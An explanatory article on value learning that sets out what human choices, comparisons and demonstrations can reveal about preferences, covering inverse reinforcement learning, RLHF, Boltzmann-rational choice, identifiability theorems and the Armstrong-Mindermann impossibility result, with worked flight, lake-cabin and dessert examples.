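# How much human behaviour and feedback can tell an AI about human preferences

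## Reward functions, human data and bits

Value learning is AI research on how to infer what a person wants from data the person produces, such as choices, demonstrations, corrections, ratings and clicks. A system that acts on someone's behalf needs a way to do this because people can rarely write down everything they care about in a form that a machine can optimise. The field takes its tools from economics, statistics and reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can.

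Suppose an assistant books flights for a traveller it knows nothing about. Each time, she picks one of three flights without explaining why, and the assistant sees her choice. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned this situation into an exact test with simulated travellers. Every flight has four features (departure time, duration, number of stops and cost), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Every traveller gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on cost means a strong taste for cheap flights, and 0 means she doesn't care about cost. A flight's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, and the traveller picks the flight with the highest reward. Five possible values for each of four weights make 625 combinations. Qiu and colleagues dropped the traveller who is indifferent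 to everything, which leaves 624.

That weighted sum is a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action to represent what a person wants. A *state* is the situation the agent faces, here the list of flights. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as booking one of the flights. A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes, or with what probability, in each state. For example, "Always book the cheapest non-stop flight" is a policy that could suit travellers with quite different preferences.

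In this test one booking doesn't affect the next, but on a real trip it usually does. A late flight may land after the last train into town has gone, so one action changes the next state. The agent then has to add up rewards over time, normally with *discounting*. This multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 today. The best policy is the one with the highest expected discounted sum.

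### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a basic version in which the learner knows the environment (the states, the actions, how actions change states, and the discount factor) and sees the policy of an agent that behaves optimally. The learner has to find the reward function that makes this policy optimal. The paper's examples include a psychologist who watches a mouse in a maze and a marketer who watches visitors on a website. A learner could skip the reward and just copy the behaviour, but a reward function carries over to new lists of departures, while a copied habit of taking the 9:40 to Lisbon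 doesn't help when the list has no 9:40.

Economists were inferring preferences from behaviour before the term "inverse reinforcement learning" existed. Revealed-preference economics treats a buyer's choice among the options they could have had as evidence of what they prefer. Stuart Russell posed the machine-learning version in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also described the central difficulty, which they called degeneracy: the same observed behaviour is usually optimal under a large set of reward functions.

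A flight-booking example in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) shows how serious this problem can be. Alice's true weights are −1 on cost, −5 on stops and −3 on night flights. Her assistant learns from two past bookings, in which she chose a non-stop night flight over alternatives that all had stops. Her true weights explain both bookings, but so do weights of 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who *likes* paying more and flying at night. An assistant that happens to learn those weights fits both past bookings, then picks the worst flight on the next list. Alice's dislike of stops decided both bookings, so they barely constrained the other two weights.

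In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a person judges the system's outputs instead of demonstrating what to do. Usually the person makes a *comparison*, saying which of two outputs is better. A *reward model*, a network trained to predict these judgements, then scores outputs in the person's place, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to score well. The person can then judge the new policy's outputs, and the cycle can repeat. In the travel case, IRL would learn from the traveller's old bookings, while with RLHF she would compare two itineraries the assistant had drawn up. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the method to two groups who independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011, and say it played a decisive part in training large language models.

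They also list reasons to prefer judgements. A demonstration has to come from someone who can do the task well, and the learner then struggles to do better than that person. People also often don't demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Judging takes less skill, and the learner can choose what to ask. Usable feedback includes rankings, scores, corrections, advice on single actions, and plain language. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), from which Qiu and colleagues derived their flight task, inferred users' preferences from what they said when asking for a flight.

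### A model of imperfect choice

The simulated travellers never slip. Qiu and colleagues admit that this is a heavy simplification, since people don't always take the option they value most. A learner therefore needs some assumption about how rewards turn into choices, including wrong ones. The usual assumption is that people are *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled value. For an option $a$ with reward $r(a)$,

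$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta r(b)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best one takes nearly all the probability. With only two options the rule reduces to the *Bradley-Terry model*:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

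If β is 1 and flight A is better than flight B by 1, the probability that the traveller picks A is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. The probability is 88% for a difference of 2, 95% for a difference of 3, and 50% if there is no difference.

Only the difference between rewards affects the choice probabilities, so rewards of 3 and 2 produce the same choices as 103 and 102. Errors should therefore be most common when the best options have similar rewards. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, where they apply the rule to an assistant's own recommendations in the flight task. The rule also uses β and the rewards only as a product, so a careful traveller with mild tastes and a careless one with strong tastes can choose in exactly the same way.

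For decisions with later consequences, the same formula holds if an action's long-run value replaces its immediate reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives it in two ways. In the economists' derivation, the person always takes the best option, but each option's value includes a random momentary component that the observer can't see. In the machine-learning derivation, there is no hidden component, and the person gains something from keeping the choice partly random. Kang proves that, with matching scales, the two accounts predict identical behaviour, so no record of states and actions could favour one over the other. When the traveller picks the flight that the model gave a 27% chance, she may have made a mistake, or she may have had a reason that day which the assistant didn't know about. The formula fits both cases, but a helpful assistant would correct the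 mistake and respect the reason.

### Counting information in bits

With a model of choice in hand, one can measure what an answer is worth. Shrink the problem to eight candidate travellers. Each prefers either morning or evening departures, either the window or the aisle, and either a non-stop flight or a stopover with time to see a city. All eight combinations are equally likely. The *entropy* of a set of possibilities with probabilities $p_i$ measures the uncertainty about which one is true:

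$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For eight candidates at 1/8 each, this comes to 3 *bits*, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Three perfect answers are enough to identify the right candidate. A choice between two tickets that differ only in departure time cuts the eight candidates to four, a choice between two that differ only in seat cuts the four to two, and a choice between two that differ only in route leaves one.

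A badly chosen question does worse, even when the answer is perfectly honest. Suppose the assistant asks: "Are you the traveller who wants evening, aisle and stopover?" One time in eight the answer is yes and the search is over. Seven times in eight it is no, and seven candidates remain. On average the question yields 0.54 bits. This average is the *mutual information* between the answer and the reward function, the number of bits that one reveals about the other:

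$$I(R; A) = H(R) - H(R \mid A)$$

Here $H(R)$ is the entropy of the reward function before the answer, and $H(R \mid A)$ is the entropy that remains afterwards, averaged over the possible answers. If the learner can already predict the answer, the mutual information is zero.

The same calculation applies to the 624 simulated travellers, whose entropy is about 9.3 bits. A choice among three flights can carry at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so five choices carry at most 7.9 bits. Five choices therefore cannot single out an arbitrary traveller from the full list, however the options are designed.

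Real answers are noisier than that, so the learner has to adjust each candidate's probability instead of crossing candidates off. Using *Bayes' rule*, it multiplies each candidate's probability before the answer (the *prior*) by the probability that this candidate would have given the answer (the *likelihood*), then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. In the example with eight candidates, suppose that the four morning types value a morning flight at 1 more than an otherwise identical evening one, that the four evening types do the reverse, and that β = 1. The traveller picks the morning flight.

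| Candidates | Prior, each | Chance of picking the morning flight | Posterior, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four morning types | 12.5% | 73.1% | 18.3% |
| Four evening types | 12.5% | 26.9% | 6.7% |

The assistant now assigns a 73% probability to her being a morning type, up from 50%, and the entropy has fallen from 3 bits to about 2.84. No candidate has been ruled out. If her slips are independent of each other, choosing a morning flight again would raise the probability to 88%, while choosing an evening flight would return it to 50%.

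### Limit and rate

Any kind of human data can be judged by its *limit*, meaning what the learner still wouldn't know if the data never ran out, and by its *rate*, meaning how much each further answer narrows down the possibilities. Data can do well on one and badly on the other. If a traveller's preference for mornings is worth only 0.1, again with β = 1, she picks the morning flight 52.5% of the time. Unlimited data would certainly reveal her preference, but it takes roughly a thousand picks before the majority has a 95% chance of matching it.

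For the flight test, Qiu and colleagues built an ideal assistant that starts with all 624 travellers equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each pick. On fresh lists of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time, it predicted the traveller's choice 58% of the time after one observed pick and 81% after five. Nobody could extract more from those five picks, because the true traveller is always among the assistant's candidates and its model of how travellers choose is exactly right. Most learners do much worse. When 720 people played the assistant for a subset of 48 travellers, they reached 47% after five rounds. Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google, scored 37%, and 76% after the researchers trained it to imitate the ideal assistant. van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that models without such training often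 fall back on crude shortcuts, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. So a learner that fails to work out what someone wants may have had enough data and used it poorly.

In the same test, no number of error-free choices can separate two sets of weights when one is exactly double the other, and the grid contains 80 such pairs. For example, two travellers who care only about cost, one weighing it at −0.5 and the other at −1, would both take the cheapest flight from any possible list. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity representational. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and Amin and Singh argue that the two sets differ only in their units, like dollars and cents.

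Alice's bookings are also ambiguous in a way that Amin and Singh call experimental. A thousand more lists in which the only non-stop flight leaves at night would teach her assistant no more about her other tastes than the first two did. One list with two non-stop flights, a cheap one by day and an expensive one by night, would rule out the weights 1, −5 and 2 at once. Any claim about the limit is therefore a claim about unlimited data *of a given kind*, and the important question is whether the reward functions that fit that data would also agree on the choices the assistant has yet to make.

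## Theorems for unlimited data when the human's way of choosing is known

To study what behaviour can reveal in principle, theorists assume that only the reward function is unknown. The learner is given the environment, the discount factor, the exact rule by which the person turns rewards into choices, and unlimited observations. A reward function is *identifiable* from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind single it out, and *partially identifiable* if several candidates always remain. Even under these assumptions, behaviour usually leaves many candidates, and most of the theory is about how they differ and when the difference matters.

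### Two motives for the same trips

Complete indifference can explain any behaviour, because if every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal. Amin and Singh show that no number of further observations can rule out this constant reward. A learner also can't reliably detect indifference, because an indifferent person may behave exactly like someone with strong tastes. A learner that always recognised the indifferent person would have to misjudge the one with strong tastes. Amin and Singh therefore don't count it as a failure when a learner misjudges an indifferent person.

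They don't count the choice of units either. For rewards attached to states, they prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment exactly when they match after each is rescaled to give the worst state 0 and the best state 1. Indifference and the choice of units together make up the representational ambiguity. Experimental ambiguity is more worrying, because the remaining reward functions can disagree about what to do in other environments.

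A woman divides her time between a flat in the city and a cabin by a lake. Each week she either stays where she is or moves to the other place, and her discount factor γ is 0.9. Under the reward function R1, a week of staying at the lake is worth 1 and any other week is worth 0. Staying at the lake for good is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and going there from the city is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so her best plan is to go to the lake and stay there.

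Now attach a number Φ, called a *potential*, to each state, and change the reward of every step from state s to state s′ as follows:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is *potential shaping*. With Φ = 0 for the city and Φ = 10 for the lake, the rewards become:

| What she does this week | R1 | Change | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the city | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes from the city to the lake | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
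| Stays at the lake | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Goes from the lake to the city | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

R1 describes a woman who enjoys being at the lake. R2 describes a woman who loves arriving, hates leaving, and gets nothing from being there. Both go to the lake and stay.

The reason is that the changes cancel along any path she takes. The potential added on entering a state comes off again at the next step, and only the starting point is left over:

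$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every plan that starts at the lake loses 10 and every plan that starts in the city loses nothing, so the ranking of plans from each place doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Adding a constant c to all rewards is a special case, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

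R1 and R2 remain indistinguishable even if she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and judges each action by its long-run value if she acts optimally afterwards. Under both R1 and R2, going to the lake is worth 0.9 more than another week in the city, and staying at the lake is worth 1.9 more than leaving. She therefore sets out from the city 71% of the time and stays at the lake 87% of the time under either reward, so even a century of records would not show which motive she has.

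### When the ambiguity matters

Even unlimited data can leave several reward functions possible, and whether that matters depends on what the reward function will be used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a general test. Each data source divides the set of all reward functions into groups whose members would produce identical data, even in unlimited amounts. A learner can therefore find the right group but never the right member. The data are good enough for a particular use if, within each group, all the reward functions give the same result in that use.

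Here R1 and R2 share a group. This is harmless if an assistant only needs to have the car ready on the right days, but a psychologist can't learn from the woman's trips whether she enjoys the lake or dreads leaving it.

The test also shows when a better algorithm cannot help. Anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous as the object. For example, if two reward functions give every action the same long-run value, they also give the same policy and the same records of behaviour, so no algorithm can tell them apart from those records.

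Optimal behaviour leaves the largest groups of reward functions that the learner can't tell apart. In the lake example, leaving the lake could have any reward below 1.9, and staying in the city any reward below 0.9, without changing the best plan. The woman might like the drive home or find it unbearable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, one can give each state any long-run value and then choose any rewards under which the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions achieve less, by any margin. This assumes the learner sees what she would do in every state. If it sees only where she goes, the data constrain the rewards in places she never visits even less.

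Boltzmann-rational behaviour narrows this down a lot, because how often she makes a mistake depends on how much worse that action is. When she sets out from the city 71% of the time, the logarithm of the odds (71 to 29) is 0.9, which is the advantage of going over staying. The learner can therefore calculate how much worse each inferior action is, whereas perfect behaviour would show only that it is worse. The learner can also determine the scale, but only because it already knows β.

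The two remaining kinds of ambiguity are potential shaping and what Skalse and colleagues call redistribution over next states. For example, a traveller might book a tight connection that she has a 50% chance of making. Making it is worth 4 to her and missing it is worth −2, an average of 1. Rewards of 1 and 1, or of 11 and −9, have the same average. She has to book before she knows the outcome, so her bookings depend only on the average.

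In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count how much of the reward remains undetermined when it depends only on the state and the action, and not on the next state. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one number per state free. The lake example has four rewards, two observed percentages and two free numbers, while a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves has 400 rewards and 100 free numbers. Cao and colleagues show that the free numbers are the long-run values of the states. For any choice of these values, exactly one reward function is consistent with both the values and the observed policy. The ambiguity arises because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it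 leads, and behaviour in a single environment shows only the total.

### What comparisons add

A learner that can ask for comparisons can easily distinguish the lake woman's two motives by asking whether she prefers a week at the lake or a week of travelling there. Under R1 the stay is better by 1, so she picks it 73% of the time. Under R2 the journey is better by 9, so she almost always picks the journey.

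The question works because it asks about short pieces of her life. Skalse and colleagues distinguish *trajectories*, which are whole courses of events from a starting state onwards, from *fragments*, which are finite stretches that can begin anywhere. They assume that people compare either kind by its discounted sum of reward. If she compares only whole trajectories that start in the city, she again gives the same answers under R1 and R2, because shaping changes all those sums by the same amount.

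Comparisons raise a further question, about how much better one option is than another. *Ordinal* information gives the order of the options, and *cardinal* information also gives the sizes of the gaps. Suppose three flights have rewards 3, 2 and 0 for one traveller and 3, 1 and 0 for another. If neither ever slips, they answer every comparison identically, and no number of questions about pairs of flights will separate them. With Bradley-Terry errors and β = 1, they come apart:

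| Comparison | Traveller with 3, 2, 0 | Traveller with 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First flight over second | 73% | 88% |
| Second flight over third | 88% | 73% |
| First flight over third | 95% | 95% |

So a noisy source can reveal more than a noiseless one. The extra information, how much more a traveller values one flight than another, matters when outcomes are random. Suppose each traveller can take the second flight for certain or a standby ticket with even odds of the first or the third. The standby ticket is worth 1.5 to both. The first traveller should take the certain seat, which is worth 2 to her, and the second should gamble, because the certain seat is worth less than 1.5 to him. An assistant that knew only how each of them ranked the flights could not advise either. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues make an exception of noiseless comparisons. Most of the data sources they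 study are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the data arose, but noiseless comparisons may not be if that environment has random outcomes.

In their results for comparisons below, "shaping" means potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state. None of the sources gives any information about steps that can't occur.

| What the person compares | What unlimited answers leave open |
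|---|---|
| Fragments, with Bradley-Terry errors | Nothing further |
| Whole trajectories, with Bradley-Terry errors | Shaping |
| Fragments, without errors | The scale at least, and in some environments any distortion that keeps the order and the signs of the rewards |
| Whole trajectories, without errors | At least shaping and the scale |
| Gambles over whole trajectories, without errors | Shaping and the scale |

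The result in the first line is remarkable, but it requires very flexible questions. The fragments include the empty one, so the person has to be able to say whether a given week is better than nothing happening at all. The last line shows that choices can reveal cardinal information even when the person makes no errors. Economists have long used choices between gambles to measure how strongly people prefer one outcome to another.

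Inferring the gaps between options from a person's errors works only if the errors have exactly the assumed form. If a traveller presses the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the options, her answers split 90 to 10 for every pair, however large the gap. A learner that assumes the Bradley-Terry model will still convert each split into a gap of 2.2. Enough answers would reveal the mismatch in this case, because two gaps of 2.2 should add up to one of 4.4 and a split of 99 to 1, while hers stays at 90 to 10. Subtler departures from the model are harder to notice, and Skalse and colleagues warn that the result relies very heavily on the precise structure of the noise. The learner also needs enough repetitions to see any errors. With a gap of 10 and β = 1, the person errs about once in 22,000 answers. Separate theorems address how quickly a learner can learn from the answers.

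### Watching the same tastes in other circumstances

When a person's behaviour in one setting fits several explanations of their preferences, watching them in another setting can rule some out. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest route to a square x. Its behaviour fits x being the only rewarding square, but also fits a square y on the way being mildly rewarding too. If the walls are moved so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent now goes to y and stays there, then x is not the only rewarding square.

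They then ask how far a learner could get if it were free to build any environment on a given set of states, with an agent that always acts optimally. The learner starts with a knockout tournament, pairing off the states and letting the agent choose within each pair between staying put and switching. A single experiment covers all the pairs and halves the list of candidates for the best state. A second tournament finds the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and accepting a gamble between the best state and the worst. The learner adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent, which shows where the state lies on the scale from 0 to 1. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, 21 experiments are enough, with seven for each tournament and seven for the gambles.

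Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can rearrange a real agent's world so freely. The problem is harder with ordinary mazes. Their simulations used a 10 × 10 grid in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. Even with the best method that used a single maze, the estimated reward for at least one square was off by more than 5.

Cao and colleagues need only two settings, provided that the person is noisy in the known way and the settings differ enough. Suppose the woman by the lake has a brother with exactly her reward function but much less patience, with γ = 0.5. If R1 is right, he leaves the city for the lake 62% of the time. If R2 is right, he does so 99% of the time, because a reward on arrival appeals to impatient people much more than a long stay does. Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only when the discount factor in the formula is the one the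 person uses, so no single potential can leave both siblings' behaviour unchanged. Cao and colleagues prove in general that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward function determines that function up to an added constant if the agents have different discount factors or sufficiently different environments. Environments are sufficiently different, roughly, when the available actions lead to varied enough places. If the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice frequencies can cause large errors in the reward.

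A deadline can also make it possible to identify the reward from only one person's behaviour. In the last week before the cabin is sold, the woman in the city has no later weeks to consider. Under R1 she is then indifferent between going and staying, since both are worth 0 that week, while under R2 she goes to collect her 9. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues, giving conditions under which the change in behaviour as a known end approaches is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

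These results assume that the brother has the same reward function as his sister, and that the woman wants the same things in the last week as in the first. That is a strong assumption to make about people. If the siblings have different tastes, a learner that pools their behaviour will explain the difference with a reward function that neither of them has.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace Cao and colleagues' condition with one that is easier to check. They set up a system of linear equations whose unknowns are the long-run values of the states in the two environments. With n states there are 2n unknowns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. The condition held in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with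 18 states and 5 actions. Similar conditions cover three or more experts.

Random environments make the learner's task easier, though. Rolland and colleagues also prove that the reward can't be identified from any number of experts if some part of the state, such as the weather or stock market movements, evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. In the lake example, if it is equally sunny in both places and the woman can't change the weather, a bonus for every sunny week makes no difference to anything she does. Neither her behaviour nor that of any number of siblings with her tastes would therefore reveal whether she loves or hates sunshine.

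An assistant doesn't need to know whether a person likes the weather if it can't change the weather. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned from experts in some environments is good enough for a new one exactly when watching another expert there wouldn't narrow down the reward any further. In their grid world with 400 states, where wind pushes the agent about, the reward never became identifiable, but after four experts with different wind patterns, the learned reward also produced the right policy under new winds. In a model of a firm that invests under random productivity shocks, they had only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to identify the reward, but the learned reward still predicted behaviour when the shocks became many times larger.

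They also restricted the candidate rewards for the same firm to weighted sums of three quantities (output, capital and investment), and two environments were then enough to determine the reward exactly. The simulated travellers of Qiu and colleagues, whose rewards have four weights, are easier to learn about for the same reason. This approach requires someone to know beforehand which features people care about.

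Combining different kinds of data can also reduce ambiguity about the reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together are strictly less ambiguous than either alone if each separates some reward functions that the other does not. They add that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities within one fixed environment. They consider data from several environments more promising than several kinds of data from one.

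### Fixing the reward by convention

Economists found the same ambiguity in models of repeated decisions. According to Kang, a 2002 proof by Magnac and Thesmar shows that if two reward functions give the same choice probabilities in the same environment and with the same discount factor, they can differ only by a potential attached to states. Cao and colleagues later obtained the same theorem in the language of machine learning, because the two fields' models predict identical behaviour.

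The economists' usual remedy is an *anchor action*, one action in each state whose reward the analyst declares in advance, normally as 0. In John Rust's model of a bus company that must decide when to replace engines, the anchor is replacement, whose cost the model takes as given. Everything else then follows in three steps:

1. The logarithms of the choice probabilities give the difference in long-run value between every action and the anchor.
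2. Since the anchor's own reward is 0, its long-run value comes entirely from the future, and this gives an equation with exactly one solution for the value of each state.
3. Subtracting the value of the future from the value of each action leaves its immediate reward.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is fair as long as the analyst stays in one environment. At the lake, though, the three steps give R1 if the analyst sets the value of moving to 0 in both places, and R2 if the analyst sets the value of staying to 0 in both places instead. Her trips fit both conventions equally well, so the analyst's choice of convention determines which of the two motives the steps give.

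The choice between R1 and R2 matters once the road changes. Suppose snow now forces her to turn back half the time when she sets out from the city. Someone with R1 still goes to the lake when she can and stays there. If R2 is a table of rewards for states and actions, *setting out* from the city gives a reward of 9 whether or not she gets through. The best plan under this table is to leave the lake as soon as she arrives, accept the −10, and return to the city to keep setting out. An assistant with that reward function would keep driving her away from the place she loves. If the 9 were for *arriving* at the lake instead, the best plan would be to stay there. The old data couldn't show whether the 9 was for setting out or arriving, because on the open road she arrived every time she set out.

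### Carrying a reward to a new environment

Skalse and colleagues prove a general and much stronger version of this. For any true reward function, training environment and new environment, there is a second reward function that gives every action the same average reward as the true one in training. Wherever the two environments' transition probabilities differ, this second function can be chosen to give any average reward in the new environment.

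In the tight-connection example, the traveller made the connection half the time in training. The true rewards of 4 for making it and −2 for missing it therefore averaged 1, but so did rewards of 11 and −9, or −9 and 11. If a new timetable raises the chance of making it to 90%, the true rewards average 3.4, while the other two pairs average 9 and −7. A learner that had settled on the last pair would steer the traveller away from the trip even though it had become better. Other pairs that average 1 in training can give any average under the new timetable.

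This applies to every data source that one can compute from the long-run values of actions, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour. But the traveller can also compare a trip on which she made the connection with one on which she missed it, and her answers constrain the two rewards separately. So comparisons of outcomes can support transfer in cases where observing behaviour can't, at least for events that could already happen in training.

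The theorem also requires that the reward can depend on the next state. If it can depend only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, and the only freedom left is the one number per state that Cao and colleagues found. That can still be enough to ruin a policy, as the snowed-in road shows. The restriction also excludes preferences people actually have, since they care whether they make the connection and not only whether they booked it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the next state in the reward for this sort of reason, arguing that simpler formulations miss important structure. They bring the results for optimal and noisy behaviour into a single framework, which also covers learners whose model of human choice is wrong.

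Kang (2026) studies what a practical method, adversarial IRL, can recover within these limits. The method trains a classifier to tell an expert's steps from those of the learner's current policy. The classifier's score is built from a reward part and a potential part, which training is meant to separate. Kang shows that even perfect training yields only the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which the economists' first step already used. Recovering the reward from this requires rewards that depend on the state alone, an environment without randomness, and data that cover a well-connected set of states. If any one of these conditions fails, the earlier ambiguity returns.

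Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take an anchor as given and study how best to use the resulting reward in an environment with different dynamics or a different discount factor. Estimating the reward first and then planning with it as if it were correct passes any estimation errors directly into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve estimation and planning as one system, which cancels the main effect of those errors, and they support the analysis with tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment. Their guarantees concern the reward function that the anchor picks out, so with "staying is worth 0" as the anchor, even a perfect estimate would send the woman back into the snow.

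## Theorems and arguments for the case where the human's rationality is unknown

The identifiability theorems assume the learner knows how the person chooses. With real people it doesn't, so it has to work out both what someone wants and how well she pursues it. For example, Nora always picks cake over fruit for dessert at home, and fruit over cake at lunch with her doctor. She may love cake and want the doctor's approval, or she may prefer fruit and give in to temptation when nobody is watching. Both explanations fit all her choices, but an assistant that does her shopping should buy cake in the first case and fruit in the second.

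### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour as the result of two unknowns, the reward function R and the *planner* p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy π, and it contains all of the person's skill, confusion and bias. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the observed behaviour if p(R) = π. To rule out a shortage of data as the source of the difficulty, they assume that the learner already knows the environment and the complete policy. The learner can therefore predict what the person will do in every situation, and further observation would teach it nothing.

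The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Suppose we claim that Nora's only wish is to own a lighthouse. This claim fits her behaviour perfectly if we pair it with a planner that outputs "cake at home, fruit with the doctor" whatever she wants.

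When the learner knows the planner, seeing the same person in new environments can remove much of the ambiguity about their reward function. This doesn't work when the planner is unknown, because the policy may already cover every environment, and the planner that ignores rewards reproduces all of it. Bayes' rule doesn't help either. To calculate how probable Nora's behaviour is under a given reward function, the learner has to average over planners, which requires a prior over planners that it can't get from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a case of David Hume's principle that a description of what is doesn't imply what ought to be without an extra premise.

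An assistant might hope to limit the damage by playing safe. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function gives it a regret of at least half the largest regret possible:

$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

If rewards range from −1 to 1 and Nora hates cake and loves fruit, an assistant that always serves her cake loses 2 per dessert, the maximum. An assistant that tosses a coin to choose between them loses 1 on average if she strongly prefers either one, and no other probability of serving cake gives a smaller worst-case loss. Since every reward function is compatible with Nora's behaviour, watching her doesn't help the assistant reduce that worst-case loss.

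### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Impossibility results of this kind usually disappear once the learner prefers simple hypotheses. A planner that ignores all rewards looks like a cheat, and one might expect a preference for simplicity to eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any behaviour:

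| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the observed behaviour whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing and acts by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and always picks the worst option |

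None of these pairs would help an assistant, and all of them are short. A program for the pair with a reward of 0 can be built from the shortest program that generates any compatible pair. A few more instructions run that program's planner on its reward function, which yields Nora's policy. A few more turn the policy into a planner that ignores its input and attach a reward of 0. The resulting program is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair, including the true one. The same construction works for the other two pairs.

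Another rival account is harder to dismiss because it is as detailed as the true one. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does what p would do if every reward had the opposite sign. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. If Nora prefers cake to fruit and chooses well, then in the reversed account she prefers fruit and reliably chooses the option she likes less. Changing the two signs adds almost nothing to program length. A learner that gives the two accounts equal probability will assign cake and fruit the same expected reward, and one that settles on the reversed account will work against her preferences as competently as it can.

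Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result is false in some languages. For example, a language could use the symbol 0 for the true pair and require a million symbols for every rival. So they prove the result for languages in which a short list of operations, such as running a planner or reversing two signs, adds at most a small constant c to the length. Ordinary programming languages plausibly qualify, since picking the highest-scoring action takes only a loop and a comparison.

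Even if c is small, a simplicity prior could strongly favour either the true pair or its reverse. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of program, so a gap of ten bits makes one account about a thousand times likelier than the other. The proof limits the size of this gap but doesn't show which pair is shorter, so the prior may favour the wrong one.

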